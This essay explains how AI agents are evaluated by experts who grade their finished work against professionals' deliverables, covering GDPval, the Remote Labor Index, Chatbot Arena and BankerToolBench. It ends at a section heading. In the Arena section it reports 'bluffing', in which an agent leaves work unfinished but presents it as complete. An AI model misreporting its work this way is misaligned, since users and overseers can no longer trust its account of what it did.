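# Expert-graded work deliverables as a measure of AI agent helpfulness

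## What it means to judge an AI agent by its finished work

An AI agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and files and runs it in a loop. The scaffold lets the model search the web, run code and work through many steps without a person involved in each one. Users increasingly give agents whole assignments and get back a deliverable, which is the finished file or files a client or employer asked for, such as a report, spreadsheet, slide deck or 3D model. Since 2025, several research groups have measured agents on this kind of work. They give agents real professional assignments and ask people, usually from the occupation concerned, to judge the results against what a human professional made from the same instructions.

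In OpenAI's GDPval, a model has to produce a finished deliverable for each of a set of requests from 44 occupations, often with reference files attached. Experts from the same occupation then rank the model's deliverable against a professional's, without labels showing which is which (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025).

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is a set of 240 projects that human professionals had already finished, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The main measure in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the automation rate, the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

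### How "helpful" became a training target

Suppose a sales director wants a forecast for the next quarter, with a spreadsheet of expected sales by region and a short memo explaining the figures to the board. In 2021, a language model could at best have advised her on how to make one. Its output was text in a chat window, and the methods for judging AI assistants developed around that kind of output.

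Much of the vocabulary comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed to call an AI system "aligned" if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They chose these words for being simple and memorable, but conceded that the words are also ambiguous. They wrote that a helpful assistant should make a clear attempt at the task, concisely and efficiently, and ask for information it lacks. Ideally, it should also steer people away from ill-informed requests, such as building a website in assembly language, a notation close to the processor's own instructions. An appendix sets a higher standard, defining a helpful assistant as one that always tries to do what is in the humans' best interests.

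Best interests are hard to observe, so the group instead used an interface that showed a user two replies to the same message and asked which was more helpful and honest. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then used this interface on a large scale in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They paid crowdworkers, people who take small online jobs, to chat with a model about any text-based task. At each of the model's turns, the worker chose between two candidate replies, and the conversation continued from there. A conversation typically yielded about four choices, and the three batches of helpfulness data contained about 118,000 choices in total. A judgement about which of two single replies is better is a turn-level preference.

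The researchers used these choices to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which reply a person would choose. They then used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that shifts a model towards whatever earns more reward. They left the meaning of "helpful" to the workers, writing that their aim was "not to define or prescribe" it.

That openness had drawbacks. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to check facts much, and workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. The preference model had a similar weakness. It strongly favoured a fluent account of the US presidential election that gets the number of electors wrong over a plain admission of ignorance. The researchers had written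 that pair by hand, and it looked unlike the model's training data, so it may exaggerate the weakness. Still, in practice "helpful" had come to mean whichever of two texts a person preferred after reading both, usually without looking anything up.

### From votes to a score

The best-known public ranking of language models relies on the same kind of choice. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where a visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues preferred comparisons to marks because it is difficult to get tens of thousands of strangers to apply the same grading scale.

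To turn the votes into a ranking they use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every model $m$ gets a number $\xi_m$, and the probability that voters prefer $m$ to a rival $m'$ depends only on the difference between their numbers:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

A computer then searches for the set of numbers under which the recorded votes are most probable. Chatbot Arena had earlier published Elo scores, a system from chess, and switched because the Bradley-Terry estimates are statistically better. The two share a curve. On the Elo scale a base of 10 replaces $e$, and the formula divides the difference in ratings $R$ by 400:

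$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{m'} - R_m)/400}}$$

If $m$ is 400 points above $m'$, the exponent is −1 and the probability that $m$ wins is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%, which is ten wins for every loss. The formula can compare longer work as well as short replies. Mazeika and colleagues use the same 400-point convention to rank agents by whole deliverables.

Because only differences between scores count, adding 1,000 points to every model would not change any predicted vote. A leaderboard position therefore doesn't show whether a model's work is good enough to use. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, on an average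 of 17.1%. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. Voters had become harder to satisfy, but the ranking barely changed as a result. Models across the whole platform improved a great deal over the period, and Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model of August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one of May 2023. Voters still rejected both replies about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

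The sales director needs to know whether she can send the forecast to the board, which she cannot learn from a ranking of the agents that could have written it. A human professional's work on the same assignment, called the reference deliverable, gives evaluators a fixed point of comparison. Mazeika and colleagues set the human baseline at 1,000 on their Elo scale for this purpose. This probably does not solve the whole problem, because the automation rate also depends on what evaluators think a reasonable client would accept, and their standards may rise over time, much as the voters' did.

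### What changes when the agent works for hours

In the data Chiang and colleagues described in early 2024, the average conversation had 1.3 turns and the average reply was 269 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or roughly 200 words. A visitor can read two such replies quickly. The tasks in GDPval, by contrast, take an experienced professional seven hours on average.

An agent asked for the quarterly forecast might open three years of order records, remove duplicates, choose a method for seasonal swings, build a workbook with linked formulas and write the memo. It then posts a message saying that the forecast is ready and sales should rise by 6%. A vote on that message rates only the agent's summary of its work. Voting at every turn, as the crowdworkers did in 2022, is not much better. The director would have to stop the work every few minutes to say which of two ways of removing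 duplicates she prefers, and if she could answer that, she might not have needed the agent. She could instead run two agents side by side and vote at the end, but she would then have to check both workbooks, because the closing messages would not show her which forecast is better.

The operators of the voting site ran into this problem themselves. In June 2026 the site, now called Arena, published a separate leaderboard for agents that does not use pairwise votes. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens. The first version combined five signals: whether the user marks the task a success, whether praise outnumbers complaints, whether the agent carries out corrections, how fast it recovers from a failed command, and whether it tries to use tools that do not exist. Arena updated the signals and their definitions in November 2026. In one week the platform logged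 128,244 sessions, averaging about 16 tool calls each, and users downloaded files more than 50,000 times. In most opening messages, users handed over a whole job rather than asking for advice.

Arena also reports what it calls "bluffing," in which the agent leaves part of the job undone but presents the result as complete. Bluffing is rarer than ordinary incompleteness, but it shows the weakness of judging an agent by its reply, because someone who reads only the closing message will tend to prefer the agent that claims to have finished.

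Arena's signals cover more of the work than a vote on two texts does, but three of the five depend on how the user reacts during the session, and a user who presses "approve" may have looked at only one tab of the workbook. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index instead have the completed files judged by people who can tell good work from bad.

### Reply, deliverable and outcome

Three different objects are in play here, and a claim that an agent "did well" can refer to any of them.

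Halfway through the work, the director might ask the agent whether to treat the March trade fair as a one-off. She can judge its reply immediately from what she knows about her own business, so a turn-level preference is a reasonable way to record her opinion.

The workbook and the memo are the deliverable. To judge them, a financial analyst has to check that the regional figures add up to the total, that the growth assumption has a reason behind it, and that the memo and the workbook give the same figures. Comparing them with another analyst's forecast from the same records makes omissions easier to spot.

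The company then orders stock based on the forecast. If a formula counted returned goods as sales, the warehouse may be full by June, or a colleague may notice the error in time and spend a day fixing it. Outcome value, which is what the director is paying for, is what the work is worth in use after accounting for errors, repairs and later consequences.

The outcome is not simply the best of the three to measure, because it depends partly on luck and arrives late. A sound forecast can miss because a large customer goes bankrupt, and a careless one can be right by chance. One quarter's sales are therefore weak evidence about one forecast, and it takes many forecasts for the luck to average out. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that evaluators could judge only after a wait, such as search engine optimisation, where the result is a website's position some weeks later. Their measure stops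 at the handover by design, and GDPval's comparison stops there too. A finished file is bigger than a reply and closer to the point of use, but only evidence about outcomes can show whether grades on files predict them better than votes on replies do.

### An indicator of helpfulness or a definition of it

An operational definition fixes the meaning of a word by naming a procedure. For example, one could define an agent's helpfulness as its win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judge its deliverable better than or as good as the human's. An indicator is a weaker kind of measure, useful because it tends to change with the quantity of interest, though either can change without the other.

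Suppose the graders had ranked the agent's forecast, which filled the warehouse, above the analyst's. Under the operational definition, the agent was more helpful than the analyst, regardless of the surplus stock. If the grade is only an indicator of helpfulness, the surplus stock is evidence against the grade, and someone should find out why the graders did not notice the formula.

The distinction matters more once developers train on the measure. Bai and colleagues found that their preference model's scores predicted human choices well in the ordinary range but became unreliable when training pushed them much higher. They had declined to define "helpful", and then optimised a model against these scores as a stand-in for it. Grades on deliverables can become unreliable in the same way. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the announcement of GDPval,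 says that the company trained an internal, experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its GDPval performance would improve, and that it did.

The people who built these evaluations mostly don't claim that they define helpfulness. Patwardhan and colleagues present GDPval as a measure of model capabilities, and as an earlier sign of economic impact than adoption figures, which lag behind the technology. Mazeika and colleagues want to track how much remote work AI can automate, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* has the same aim in reporting on newer models. OpenAI's announcement comes closest to claiming a measure of helpfulness when it describes tracking how models "can help people in the real world". In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an outside review for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress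 on these benchmarks to correlate with real utility, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI can take over an entire digital profession.

Treating a win rate or an automation rate as the definition of helpfulness therefore requires a separate argument. Doing so also leaves out part of what Askell and colleagues meant by the word. GDPval supplies the full context of each task in the request, so a model has little reason to ask a question, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require interaction with the client. Suppose the agent notices that the order records list one region twice, and asks the director which entries are right before it builds anything. She would probably call that helpful, but in a one-shot test nobody is there to answer, so an agent that stops to ask has delivered no forecast. OpenAI acknowledges this gap, noting that a lawyer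 may have to talk to the client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write.

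## How the tasks and the human reference work are chosen

In both evaluations, agents have no one to answer their questions because of how the researchers chose the tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues started with statistics on the US economy and narrowed them down to individual assignments, which experts wrote for them. Mazeika and colleagues started with jobs that freelancers had already finished. These choices also determine whose work an agent has to match.

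### GDPval: from national statistics to an assignment

Patwardhan and colleagues selected every sector that contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product in the second quarter of 2024. Nine sectors qualified, from real estate (13.8%) down to information (5.4%), and together they make up about three quarters of the economy. The group limited the selection because of its budget and plans to add more industries.

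Within each sector they ranked occupations by total pay, which is roughly the number of workers times the average wage. A large occupation can therefore rank high on modest individual wages, and customer service representatives are on the list along with lawyers. An occupation also had to be mostly digital. To decide this, the group used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. They had the model GPT-4o label every task $t$ of an occupation as digital ($d_t = 1$) or physical ($d_t = 0$), and gave each task a weight $a_t$ from O*NET's ratings of its frequency $f_t$, importance $i_t$ and relevance $r_t$:

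$$a_t = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{f_t}{7} + \frac{i_t}{5} + \frac{r_t}{100}\right), \qquad D = \frac{\sum_t a_t d_t}{\sum_t a_t}$$

Each divisor is the maximum of its rating scale, so $D$ is the weighted share of tasks that are digital. The cut-off was 60%. The final list has 44 occupations, with four in retail and five in each of the other eight sectors. Workers in these occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

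The experts who wrote the tasks needed at least four years of experience in the occupation and had 14 on average. About one applicant in ten was selected. Each expert wrote a request based on work from their own career, attached any files it needed and supplied a finished deliverable. OpenAI's models screened the submissions for obvious faults, such as a missing file or a job that would take five minutes, but their feedback was only advisory. Then a generalist checked the task against the project's rules, and someone from the same occupation checked that it was typical of the work and that a colleague could complete it from the material supplied. A third reviewer worked with the writer to revise the task until it was good enough. Each task had at least three human reviews and about five on average. Most of the reviewers also wrote tasks, so the reviews are better evidence that these experts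 agreed with each other than that outsiders would agree with them.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the headline scores come from this public set. A score for pharmacists alone would rest on five tasks. Because each occupation has the same number of tasks, general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion a year in total, count as much toward the average score as concierges, who earn $1.8 billion.

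How much of the 44 occupations' work the tasks cover depends on how finely that work is divided. In O*NET's classification, the public set includes 26 of 41 broad "work activities" (63%) but only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks (14%). Mazeika and colleagues object that O*NET's activity lists are too broad, since even the most detailed one has entries as general as retrieving information from electronic sources. Experts rated the public tasks 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness, but nobody drew the tasks at random from a record of people's work. An expert who has to think of a suitable assignment will probably choose one with a clear beginning and a file at the end.

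These construction figures are the same in the first version of the paper, from October 2025, and the one published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, but the wording became more careful. Patwardhan and colleagues first wrote that model deliverables matched or beat the experts' in "just over half" of the tasks, although the best model's figure was 47.6%. They changed this to "just under half" in the conference version. They also narrowed the abstract's description of the tasks from economically valuable tasks in general to "knowledge-work tasks".

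### The Remote Labor Index: from past jobs to a project

Mazeika and colleagues recruited freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients usually hire for single jobs. They started with its 64 categories of work and removed those that broke their rules, which left 43 (an appendix gives 45). In each remaining category, they posted a job asking for samples of past work. The 358 freelancers they recruited had an average of 89 earlier jobs on the site and provided 550 projects at an average price of $41.

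More than half of these failed the review. The final set has 240 projects, including some from other sources. The group found 33 examples online and got their makers' permission, along with time and price figures. Seven more came from freelancers hired for unusual categories or custom work. Together with the 207 from the original job posts, these add up to 247, not 240, and the paper does not explain the difference.

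A project consists of the brief, the input files and the human deliverable, and for the Upwork projects the freelancer supplied all three. One brief asks for three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts for an apartment, and comes with a floor plan and photographs. The researchers put each brief into a standard form, kept the client's wording where they could, and replaced company names and logos with invented ones. The set covers 23 Upwork categories and includes a lot of video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers cannot train on them. GDPval's 220 requests, by contrast, are available for anyone to download.

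Freelancers reported how long each project took and what it cost. The mean time was 28.9 hours, the median was 11.5 hours, and the mean price was $633. To check whether these figures are typical, Mazeika and colleagues looked at 275 jobs completed by a random sample of 60 Upwork freelancers and found about the same average time.

The table sets these figures beside the ones in the appendix of the GDPval paper.

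| | GDPval, all tasks | GDPval, public set | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks or projects | 1,320 | 220 | 240 |
| Mean hours | 8.6 | 9.5 | 28.9 |
| Median hours | 4 | 5 | 11.5 |
| Longest, in hours | 605 | 100 | 450 |
| Mean value | $391 | $398 | $633 |
| Median value | $147 | $175 | $200 |

GDPval's means in the table are higher than the seven hours that Patwardhan and colleagues give in their main text. Their cost analysis uses 404 minutes, or nearly seven hours, for the public set. Their estimates of time saved start from that figure, so seven hours is the average to use alongside them. The median better describes an ordinary task, because a few very long tasks pull the mean up. All of these times are the experts' own estimates, which reviewers checked. The Remote Labor Index also relies on what people remembered or wrote down, and it has times for 84% of projects and prices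 for 95%.

### A reference made for the test and one from a past job

The median prices in the table are close, although the median freelance project takes more than twice as long. This is partly because the two groups calculated value differently. Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied the expert's hours by the median US wage for the occupation, while Mazeika and colleagues recorded what the freelancer earned or, in some cases, would charge to do the work again. Dividing mean value by mean hours gives about $42 an hour for GDPval's public set and $22 for the Remote Labor Index. Price is weak evidence of quality, since it also depends on where workers live and how many compete for a job. But agents have to match heavily screened senior professionals in GDPval and experienced freelancers in the Remote Labor Index.

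The human deliverables also came about in different ways. The technology site Gizmodo reported when GDPval came out that each expert designed tasks and produced the human example of how to do them. The assignments come from real work, but Patwardhan and colleagues told the experts to leave out confidential material, and the experts replaced anything that slipped through with realistic fiction. The experts had no client waiting for the file, but they knew that reviewers would look at their work, which may have made them more careful than usual. OpenAI also paid occasional bonuses for faster production, subject to quality checks, which may have made them less careful.

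An expert who writes both the request and the answer, with the finished spreadsheet in mind, will tend to mention in the request whatever the spreadsheet contains. This helps the agent by telling it what to include, but it also makes the reference fit the request better than most work fits the email that prompted it.

Clients have usually paid for deliverables from past jobs, but not for GDPval's references. Mazeika and colleagues rely on this advantage when they require that every human deliverable would satisfy a reasonable client. Some of their projects were custom work for the benchmark or came from the web, though, so the advantage doesn't apply to the whole set. Payment is also weak evidence of outcome value, because the client usually pays around the time of handover, before, for example, a builder has tried to work from a floor plan. Freelancers also chose which samples to sell, so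 they probably held back the jobs that went badly.

Old work can also contain things the brief does not ask for, perhaps because the client requested them later in a call. Where Mazeika and colleagues noticed such extras, they kept them out of the brief and told evaluators to ignore them. Fewer than 20 projects have evaluator notes of any kind, so this seems to have been a minor problem, as far as the researchers could tell from the files.

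Neither group reports a comparison of two professionals' deliverables on the same assignment. A second analyst, given the sales director's records, might have made a clearly better or clearly worse forecast. Without that comparison, nobody knows how many of an agent's wins and losses would also occur between two competent people. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators are supposed to forgive an agent's minor flaws if the human deliverable has similar ones, so a weak reference makes a project easier to pass. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in GDPval, whose estimates of time and cost do not account for the possibility that the professional's own work is not good enough.

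### The work that selection removes

Patwardhan and colleagues exclude physical work and tasks that need personal data, proprietary software, communication between people or a lot of tacit knowledge (know-how that people learn on the job and rarely write down). An analyst at the sales director's company would get the order records from the company's own sales system, remember that one regional manager always books orders late, and call the warehouse about returned goods. A GDPval task would start after those steps, with the records already in a file.

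These exclusions don't fit well with how GDPval chose its occupations. GDPval illustrates its digital score with counter and rental clerks, who score 63.9% against a cut-off of 60%. GPT-4o classified answering the telephone as digital work, and that task contributes 6.6 points. Without it, the score would be 57.2% and the occupation would have been excluded. Clerks are therefore included partly because of conversations with customers, which the tasks leave out. Other occupations score far above the cut-off and would stay in, but results for nurses or customer service representatives still cover only the part of their job that produces a document.

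Mazeika and colleagues exclude more kinds of work. They leave out work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring, and work that needs a team, such as project management. They excluded legal work mostly because of personal data, and desktop applications and back-end software because evaluators view everything in a web browser. They also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of these projects, so including them would provide little information.

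That last decision makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but it changes what the automation rate measures. Suppose that writing of this kind made up a tenth of all freelance projects and that agents could complete half of it. Including it would raise a low automation rate by almost five percentage points. Leaving out client contact and teamwork probably raises the rate, since agents might do worse at those than on self-contained files. The automation rate therefore doesn't estimate the share of all freelance work that AI can do, and it isn't clear whether it is higher or lower than that share. Mazeika and colleagues warn that an agent with a perfect score could still do worse than humans on the kinds of work they left out.

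The exclusion that matters most for claims about outcomes is the one mentioned above, of work that evaluators cannot judge on the spot, such as search engine optimisation. The deliverable might be a list of changes to a website's pages. Experts could grade such lists, and a few weeks later someone could check whether the lists they preferred had moved websites up in search results. The rule therefore removes the projects that could be used to test whether grades predict outcomes.

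The rule still allows work whose value depends on later events. One project in the Remote Labor Index is to make two Halloween advertisements for Facebook, with a discount code for a sale. An evaluator can see at once whether the code is there and whether the design looks professional, so the project qualifies. The client presumably wanted people to use the code, but the evaluation doesn't measure whether they did. The rule selects projects by whether a grader can judge them today, and later consequences are not measured for either the included or the excluded projects. Even if grades were found to match outcomes for the included projects, it would be risky to assume the same for the excluded ones, where a good-looking file is a poorer guide to the result.

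### What a complete request leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much a model depends on the detail in GDPval's requests. They rewrote the prompts without some of the context, such as where in the files to find particular data, how to approach the problem or what format the result should have. The new prompts averaged 42% of the originals' length in tokens. GPT-5 did worse on them in expert grading, in particular because it struggled to work out the missing context. The win rates from this test differ from the headline ones because the test used an earlier version of the public set.

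Even the shortened prompts were probably still fairly long. According to the documentation for EvalScope, a tool for running AI evaluations, the 220 public prompts average about 2,743 characters, or more than 400 words. 42% of that is about 1,150 characters, slightly more than the shortest full prompt in the set. By comparison, the sales director might write only "Can you do the forecast for Thursday's board, same as last time?"

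A weakness of the experiment is that Patwardhan and colleagues do not report giving the shorter prompts to professionals, who would also have done worse with them. If graders compared GPT-5's files with references made from the full request, the model may have lost points for choosing a sensible format that didn't match an instruction it never received. The result is good evidence that GPT-5 needed the details, but it doesn't show that the model needed them more than a person would.

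The experts who graded the work also rated how clear the original requests were. They called 89% of the tasks well specified, meaning that the instructions closely matched the clarity and detail they would expect in practice. They found about 8% too vague and 3% too detailed. The graders were rating written requests, and by the time anyone writes a full request, someone has usually decided what the job is. The ratings are therefore compatible with the admission by Patwardhan and colleagues that, outside a test, finding out what a task involves is often work in itself. The review process also partly explains the high share, because reviewers had already checked that a colleague could complete each task from the material supplied, and writers had revised their requests before any grader saw them.

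Much of the professional skill in a GDPval task is therefore already in the request, which someone with long experience wrote and several reviewers improved. To write an equally good request, the sales director would have to decide which records count, how to treat the March trade fair and what the board needs to know. She might have wanted help with those decisions. Some later evaluations require the agent to find its own context.

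The Remote Labor Index goes further by including "Do not ask any questions" in its standard instructions to agents. An agent therefore can't show that it is good at the questions and warnings Askell and colleagues wanted from a helpful assistant. If the brief for the apartment asks for a layout that won't fit, the agent can at best deliver something close and mention the problem in a note.

A single attempt also leaves out revision. A client who gets a floor plan with one door in the wrong place would normally send it back with a comment, and an agent might fix the door in a minute. In the Remote Labor Index, if the misplaced door makes the plan unacceptable, this agent gets the same failing result as one that could not draw the plan at all. The lack of a second round can therefore make agents look less helpful than they would be in an office, although complete requests probably have the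 opposite effect.

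## How experts compare an AI deliverable with a professional's

Whether one misplaced door ruins a floor plan's grade depends on what the grader has to decide. In GDPval, graders decide which of two files is better. In the Remote Labor Index, they decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's file. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) asked investment bankers how close an agent's work was to something they would send to their boss.

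BankerToolBench is a set of 100 assignments of the kind junior investment bankers do, such as valuing a company in a spreadsheet and presenting the result in slides. An AI judge produces its main scores, but bankers also reviewed some of the work, and the table gives the results of their review.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | BankerToolBench, human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which deliverable is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this as the commissioned work? | How close is this to something you would send to your boss? |
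| Standard | A professional's deliverable | The brief and a professional's deliverable | The banker's own judgement |
| Possible answers | Win, tie or loss | Fails, meets or exceeds the standard | Five steps from "unusable" to "sendable as-is" |
| Graders | Three for each of a model's three attempts | Three, with a majority vote | 21 bankers, 172 ratings |
| Does the grader know which file is the AI's? | Not officially | Yes | Yes |

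### GDPval: which file is better

Patwardhan and colleagues had each grader read the request and its attachments, rank two or more deliverables and explain the ranking in writing. Each model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three graders judged every attempt. That makes nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 in total per model.

A comparison took over an hour on average. A grader's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes, and later ones were presumably faster because the grader already knew the request. At an hour per comparison, testing one model takes about 2,000 hours of expert time, or somewhat less when graders rank several files at once.

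Graders consider structure, style and appearance as well as correctness, and each decides how much weight to give them. One expert may forgive a small arithmetic error in a well-organised report, while another may prefer a plainer report that is correct. Graders also rank the files only against each other, with no minimum standard, so an agent can win because the professional's file was poor, or lose with good work because the professional's was excellent.

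### The Remote Labor Index: what a reasonable client would accept

Mazeika and colleagues describe their evaluators as "trained workers and subject experts", so not every evaluator comes from the occupation concerned. The leaderboard page, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, simply calls them trained experts. They study videos and written instructions before they start. For each project they read the brief, look at the human deliverable and then examine the agent's files. They choose one of three ratings and write a justification:

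1. The agent's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the human's, or is much worse, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the human's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The same as 2, and its overall quality is higher than the human's.

Ratings of 2 and 3 count towards the automation rate.

Evaluators judge the work from an imaginary client's point of view so that their own taste doesn't decide the verdict. An evaluator who dislikes a colour scheme should still pass it if most clients would be content. The real client, however, accepted only the human's work, and the price was part of that decision. The average project cost $633, while the average agent's attempt cost $2.34 to generate. A client might accept a rougher logo for $2, or might be annoyed to learn that a machine drew the one they had paid $633 for. Because the question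 is about "the commissioned work", it leaves out both possibilities.

The scale also has no clear place for work that a client would accept but that is somewhat worse than an excellent reference. A rating of 1 implies that the client would refuse the work, and a rating of 2 requires it to match the human's. Graders can excuse flaws that the reference shares, but that doesn't help when the reference has none. Few agents produced work this good in 2025, so the gap probably affected few verdicts then, but it will affect more as agents improve.

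Evaluations took 11.4 minutes on average. Evaluators could exceed the 20-minute limit if necessary, but it is short for projects that took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. The evaluations are much shorter than GDPval's partly because evaluators had instructions to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a critical flaw. Such flaws were easy to find in early agents' work, since about 18% of deliverables had corrupted files or similar technical faults and 36% were incomplete. Evaluators had to look at everything only if they were going to accept a project, so the average mostly reflects how long it takes to reject bad work. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluations to take longer as agents get better.

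Majority voting also treats split verdicts differently from GDPval's averaging. Suppose one of the three graders on every project prefers the agent's work. Averaging the verdicts gives the agent a win rate of 33%, but a majority vote gives it 0%. If two of the three prefer the agent's work, the figures are 67% and 100%.

### BankerToolBench: whether to send it

The 21 bankers rated files that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, two leading models of early 2026, had produced. The question was "How close is this to something you'd send to your VP or MD?", meaning the vice president or managing director above them. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* gives the results from the paper's chart:

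- Sendable as-is: 0%
- Needs light edits: 13%
- Needs moderate edits: 19%
- Needs major rework: 41%
- Unusable: 27%

Lau and colleagues summarise this as 0% of outputs being "client-ready", although the question was about a managing director rather than a client. The summary is fair, since a file would normally have to satisfy the director before it went to a client. The Decoder's headline is less accurate. About 500 bankers contributed to the project, mostly through surveys and by writing tasks, but only 21 gave these ratings. The article also applies the 0% figure to every model in the benchmark, although the bankers rated only two.

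A bigger problem is that Lau and colleagues do not report how bankers would rate a human colleague's file on the same scale. Three other bankers had reviewed each task's human deliverable, so those files would probably do better than the agents'. But Lau and colleagues note that work in a bank goes through several rounds of feedback, and many first drafts by junior bankers would presumably need light edits too.

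The bankers also said that in 69% of cases they would rather work from the AI's output than start from scratch. In 55% of cases, they put the chance of a bad outcome, such as a lost deal or harsh feedback, above 99% if they submitted the file unchanged. These answers are compatible because a draft can save time for someone who would never send it as it is. The question about bad outcomes comes closer to measuring outcome value than any question that GDPval's or the Remote Labor Index's graders have to answer. But the bankers' answers are only predictions, which nobody tested by submitting the files.

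### One forecast, three verdicts

Suppose an agent's quarterly sales forecast has the right figures, covers every region and comes with a clear memo. However, the agent typed in the growth rates as fixed numbers instead of linking them to the sales records, and the memo doesn't mention that the March trade fair was a one-off. The human analyst's forecast is also correct and deals with the trade fair, but its layout is confusing and its memo, which was meant to be short, runs to four pages.

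A grader following GDPval's procedure might prefer the agent's forecast to the professional's because it is easier to use. An evaluator for the Remote Labor Index would check it against the brief, find the requested regional figures and memo, and conclude that a reasonable client would accept them. A sales manager asked how close the file is to something she would send to the director might give it 4 out of 5, because she would first want to link the growth rates and add a sentence about the trade fair. The same file can therefore be better than the professional's, be acceptable to a client and still need edits, without any of the graders being wrong.

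The agent's forecast could lose to an outstanding one from the analyst and still be good enough to send. It could also win when both forecasts left out a region and no client should accept either. A win rate therefore can't be converted into a pass rate without knowing how good the human files were, and neither figure shows how much editing the agent's file still needs.

### An overall verdict or a list of checks

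Mazeika and colleagues considered using rubrics, lists of separate criteria for each project, but rejected them after preliminary tests. They found that a deliverable could meet the criteria and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. A rubric for a logo might require the company's name and no more than two colours, and a childish drawing could meet both conditions. They instead had evaluators give a single overall verdict, much as reviewers do for academic papers and grant applications. This also saves time, because an evaluator can go straight to an obvious fault without working through a long list.

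By contrast, when Lau and colleagues first let committees of bankers grade deliverables freely, different bankers pointed out very different flaws in the same file. The researchers concluded that they needed many separate checks, and their rubrics now average 150 criteria per task.

Both groups may be right about their own material. An overall verdict can reflect qualities nobody thought to list, but it depends on what the grader happens to notice. Anyone who watches an animation will see most of what is wrong with it, but a fault in a financial model may be in a cell the grader never opens. A written criterion at least gives the grader a reason to look.

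### How often two graders agree

If two competent graders often disagree about the same file, a single verdict is weak evidence of its quality. Patwardhan and colleagues measure agreement by giving each verdict a number $H$, which is 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same file, agreement is

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - |H_1 - H_2|\,\big]$$

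where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over pairs of graders. Two graders who choose the same winner score 1, two who choose opposite winners score 0, and a preference paired with a tie scores 0.5. The overall result was 70.8%.

Some of that agreement would occur by luck. As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose that graders never open the files and choose at random, preferring the model 40% of the time, declaring a tie 10% of the time and preferring the human 50% of the time. The average difference between two of them is

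$$2\,(0.4 \times 0.5 \times 1 \;+\; 0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5) = 0.49$$

so they would agree 51% of the time. The real graders did about 20 percentage points better, out of a possible 49. Statisticians call this proportion kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_{\text{observed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{0.708 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.40$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa because they considered the usual versions less suitable for ordered grades such as 0, 0.5 and 1. But weighted versions of kappa, like their own formula, give partial credit for near misses.

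The value of 0.40 is probably too high. The 70.8% covers all the models in the test, including weak ones, and graders agree more often by chance when one side nearly always wins. GPT-4o's files beat the human's in only 12.5% of comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked GPT-4o's file at random 12.5% of the time would agree 78% of the time. Agreement was highest for the less capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to those models' work being easier to tell apart from the human's, and they may well be right, but chance alone would produce the same pattern.

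Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed roughly 63% of the time on single replies, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.26. This is lower than the estimate for GDPval, but the two studies differ in their graders, tasks and treatment of ties, so the difference is only suggestive. Two experts can also disagree without either being wrong, because they may have different readers in mind. One sales director might want a forecast she can present in five minutes, while another might want every assumption written out. Averaging nine verdicts reduces the effect of such differences, but it cannot correct a bias that all the graders share.

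### Why 94.4% agreement proves little

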